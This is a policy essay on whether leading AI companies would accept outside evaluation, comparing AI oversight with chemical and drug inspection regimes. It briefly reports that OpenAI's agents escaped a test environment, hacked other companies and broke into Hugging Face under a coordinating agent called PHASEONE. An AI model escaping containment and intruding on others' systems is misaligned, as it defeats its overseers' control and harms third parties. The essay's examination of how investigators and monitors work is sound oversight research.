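In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for outside checks on their work, and two of the companies gave evaluators access. It is less clear how the companies would respond to compulsory inspection. Employees can sign a letter without committing their employer, and an executive who endorses outside evaluation may still object to the contract for it. The access companies have given outsiders is therefore better evidence of how they would respond than their leaders' statements.

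### What employees and executives said

On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) reports that senior executives also signed. The blogger Zvi counted 1,224 names the day after publication, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. That is about a quarter of the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues attributed to the top companies, though some signatories may have had non-technical jobs.

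OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In its statement, which Zvi reproduces, OpenAI accepts that the world may one day need to pace AI development and offers to help with work led by the US government. The statement includes no threshold for when pacing would be needed and no promise to give anyone access.

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma in the title is that every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each loses ground if it slows down alone.

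Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the subject at the UN Security Council on 23 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei was more specific and asked for common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents.

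The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, as The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reports. Altman and Amodei were therefore supporting international rules that Washington opposed, and they ran little risk of having to comply with them soon. The chemical industry, by contrast, had campaigned for a treaty that its own government had proposed and signed.

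Amodei's proposals for American law are more detailed. Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws until June 2026, when Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving too slowly for the technology. The accompanying framework called for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

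On 30 November Anthropic's CEO published five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and could not advance further unless its safeguards kept up.

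Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company will try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum Amodei wants in law. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its model weights better. The gap between the two waiting periods fits the prisoner's dilemma, since Anthropic seems willing to accept a longer wait if its competitors have to accept it too.

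### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
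- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
- A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The most detailed criticism is in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. That committee's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The former official points out that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should"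 adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.

This reading is slightly harsh, since the text also states that the companies "are committed to doing this". But no one can check a commitment without a standard, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Without these, a company could satisfy the third layer by hiring a sympathetic consultant for a week.

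*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has since set a deadline for the accord, telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This will show which signatories have an auditor, but not how much access each auditor has. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary promises could endanger the public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

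### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest evidence of what a frontier developer will accept comes from the investigation that followed a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms.

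OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread or whether the company's own investigation was sound. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data, and they interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth.

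For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records of individual agents' actions, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and on the third visit they received a broader set of 1,196. Until then, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. Inspectors who see only what the host selects can make such mistakes even if nobody lies to them. OpenAI corrected the problem by inviting the investigators back, which extended their work on site from the planned two days to six.

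OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general account of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators could still tell readers whether the deletions mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no payment. That $400,000 is nearly four times the highest cost reported by the seven American chemical companies in the GAO's study, though the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price.

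METR acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting and deletions, although they stand by their conclusions. METR's earlier review of several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), avoided inviting comparisons between them. A reader commenting on that report noted that participants could also leave the process without any announcement. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the law to require an investigation whenever an incident was serious enough. The commenter suggested the US agency that investigates air crashes as a model.

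Anthropic has gradually given outside evaluators more access than OpenAI has. For one review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had company computers, desks and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The table compares these terms with OpenAI's. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

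| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One incident, seven questions | The company's risks, incidents and practices |
| Access to data | Sets of data that OpenAI supplied | Internal systems |
| Off limits | OpenAI's systems and everything outside the seven questions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow deletions |
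| If they disagree about a deletion | A general statement on whether deletions mattered | METR can criticise the deletion publicly |

The right to criticise a deletion is a useful safeguard, similar to the duty of inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention to report how much access they received. Anthropic fixed the categories of permissible deletions in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), so it cannot declare a finding secret just because it is embarrassing.

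METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they matter. The METR team is also cut off from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

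These terms followed a dispute. In September Amodei said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and the safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. By 8 October Anthropic had begun to make concessions. Anthropic said that the Reuters account did not fairly describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

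Zvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. That seems right about model architecture, but METR's agreement with Anthropic still allows far more access than a chemical company has to give a visiting inspector.

Anthropic's choice of evaluator is a weaker point. It named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter that sets minimum conditions for evaluators, including control of their own findings and protection from retaliation. The letter also argues that evaluators should have no other significant business with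 the company they assess. Accenture would fail that test, but METR, which takes no payment for such reviews, would probably pass.

### What governments can already demand

Public bodies also have some access to frontier models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a June 2026 executive order asked companies for early access to their models. Congress had still not given the center a legal basis of its own, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. These arrangements therefore depend largely on the companies' cooperation and their wish to stay on good terms with the government.

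The European Union has firmer powers. Mediafax's *AI-ul ajunge pe masa Consiliului de Securitate al ONU* reports that most of the EU's AI Act, including enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could spread across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

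The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must protect trade secrets, including source code. A warning from a panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation, so the Commission does not need an accusation from a rival government. The rules cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

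A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both Meta and xAI.

Legal duties can make companies produce documents without changing much else. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions, and doubts that a law could specify a risk report well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming it. Someone on site could compare the report with what the company does.

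### Bills and lobbying in Washington

Three bills before Congress would require some form of outside evaluation. Hashim and colleagues say all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main demand on companies |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
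| MONITOR Act | Government approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for what models do to third parties unintentionally |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), 11 days before Amodei's principles appeared. The outline and the principles have much in common, including evaluators inside companies. But Amodei wants liability to depend on whether a developer took reasonable care, while the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, could hold even a careful developer liable. Government-employed evaluators would also be a bigger step than evaluators chosen by a company, because the company could not replace them.

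The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. The first version would have licensed independent organisations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on how companies build models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The revised version drops that provision.

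*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed an earlier draft, from June, that combined duties for large developers with relief from state laws. Their support may have depended on that exchange, so it is weak evidence that they would accept the duties alone. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Congressman Sam Liccardo, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that large developers already supported third-party auditing. If he is right, the remaining disagreements are about who the auditors are and what they can publish.

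Chip makers have different interests because some proposed checks would apply to their products. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to report their location. In August that year, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that building hidden controls into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. By December 2025, according to Reuters, Nvidia had developed optional software that could show which country a customer's chip was in. Nvidia seemed more willing to offer a voluntary location check than to accept a compulsory one.

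Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the Chip Security bill. Anthropic would gain from tighter controls on Chinese rivals, while Nvidia would have to build the checks the bill requires and might lose sales. Amodei's support for inspecting another company's product is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would accept inspection itself. Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger evidence, because it puts the company's own secrets at risk.

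### Comparison with chemicals and drugs

AI developers resemble the chemical industry in some respects and the drug industry in others.

| | Chemical industry | Drug industry | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Routine inspection of plants above a threshold | Limited declarations, no compulsory routine visits | Only the largest developers, but including internal work |
| Who decides access | Inspectors and host negotiate | The company has the final say | The company sets exclusions; the evaluator may object publicly |
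| Trigger | Routine selection or an accusation | An accusation approved by three-quarters of a council | Invitation, or a standing presence |
| Foreign rivals | Same rules for competitors everywhere | Fear that foreign states would abuse visits | Same rules for American rivals; export controls on China |

The framework Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Far fewer companies would qualify than the thousands that had to report under the chemical treaty, but they would face much deeper scrutiny because the framework would cover their internal models as well as their products.

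OpenAI's access terms in August were close to what PhRMA had wanted, since the company had nearly complete control over what information it released. Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to managed access, but it has no equivalent of the duty to answer a question by other means when access is refused. If METR needed to know about the architecture, Anthropic could refuse, and METR's main remedy would be to make the refusal public.

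AI companies have conceded most on what triggers an inspection. PhRMA would not accept even a rare random visit, while Anthropic has given outsiders desks. A standing presence removes much of the stigma that drug companies feared, because nobody has to explain why the evaluators came. OpenAI's investigation, by contrast, followed a public scandal and depended on the company's invitation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a middle course, in which companies log all incidents of misbehaviour and independent researchers investigate the worst or at least review the company's findings. Because this plan depends on companies logging incidents honestly, an evaluator would also need to check the log.

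The AI case differs most from the chemical case in how foreign rivals are treated. The International Council of Chemical Associations expected competitors everywhere to follow the same rules. Amodei's plan would bind American developers and hold Chinese ones back by blocking their access to chips, chip-making equipment and foreign data centres. That may give American companies time to be careful, but it offers China no part in the regime. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up.

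The chemical treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, but a country could escape the restrictions by joining. Export controls could serve the same purpose if Washington offered to relax them in return for inspections. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues regard a larger American lead as a source of leverage in negotiations. Until Washington makes such an offer, the controls give China a reason to build its own chips rather than accept inspectors.

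### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means an industry gaining control over its regulator or shaping the rules to suit itself. Donald Rumsfeld made a similar argument in 1997 about the large chemical companies that supported the CWC.

There is a serious case for the charge. Anthropic already has evaluators and risk reports, and it plans to try a short waiting period, so a law requiring all three would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Much of the cost is also fixed. If compliance cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, it would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.1 per cent for one earning $20 billion. The regulator would also have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulates,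 and might rely on auditors those companies pay.

The waiting period strengthens the case. Kommersant's *Глава OpenAI Альтман выступит в Совбезе ООН с докладом по ИИ* (2026) points out that American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down, since this could look like collusion. A law could impose the same delay on every company without that risk, and the leading companies would keep their positions while they waited. Stricter export controls would weaken Chinese developers, whose cheap open models compete with American products. Anthropic did not sign a letter that other companies signed in the summer to defend open models, though it says it has never asked for a ban.

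One reply is that the competition law problem gives honest companies a reason to ask for regulation too. If each would slow down only when the others did, and they cannot safely agree to this privately, only the government can solve the problem. The thresholds would also exempt small companies. A company seeking protection would normally ask for relief from lawsuits and state laws, which Amodei has opposed. Trump's objection in September was nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

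Sacks's charge is more convincing about the details than about the plan as a whole. The power to block a model would apply first to the companies asking for it, so asking for it would be a strange way to secure an advantage. But a company could weaken a strict law if it chose and paid its own evaluator and helped write the standard the evaluator applied. Fist and colleagues make avoiding this danger one of their tests for any policy, and reject a regulator that would be likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A company's motive for supporting a rule does not determine whether the rule is good. The chemical companies, for example, may have gained from their treaty, but inspectors still visited their plants.

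### Would support survive a detailed text?

General statements of support have been a poor guide to what an industry will accept. PhRMA endorsed the goals of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol in the same statement that set out its conditions. The Chemical Manufacturers Association continued to support the Chemical Weapons Convention after helping to write its confidentiality rules.

The AI industry has had two small tests of what firms will accept. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence in September and were bargaining over it within weeks, but Anthropic and METR then reached terms both could defend. Meta refused the European code because it objected to the detail, but a year later it signed the White House accord, which was one page long and contained hardly any detail.

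For now, US politics lets AI companies praise a strict bill while expecting that it will never become law. They have good reason to sound cooperative. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House, so even if all of them voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Company lobbyists have no need to fight over clauses until passage looks likely.

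Anthropic, and probably OpenAI, would still support a text that sent independent American evaluators into every large developer, provided that it let companies withhold a few defined secrets. Both companies have already accepted something similar. They would find it harder to accept government evaluators whom they could not refuse, especially if those evaluators could read the architecture and stop a training run. A clause admitting inspectors from China would be the hardest to accept. Amodei has called for international verification, but Anthropic does not yet disclose its architecture even to METR, an American non-profit that it chose itself.
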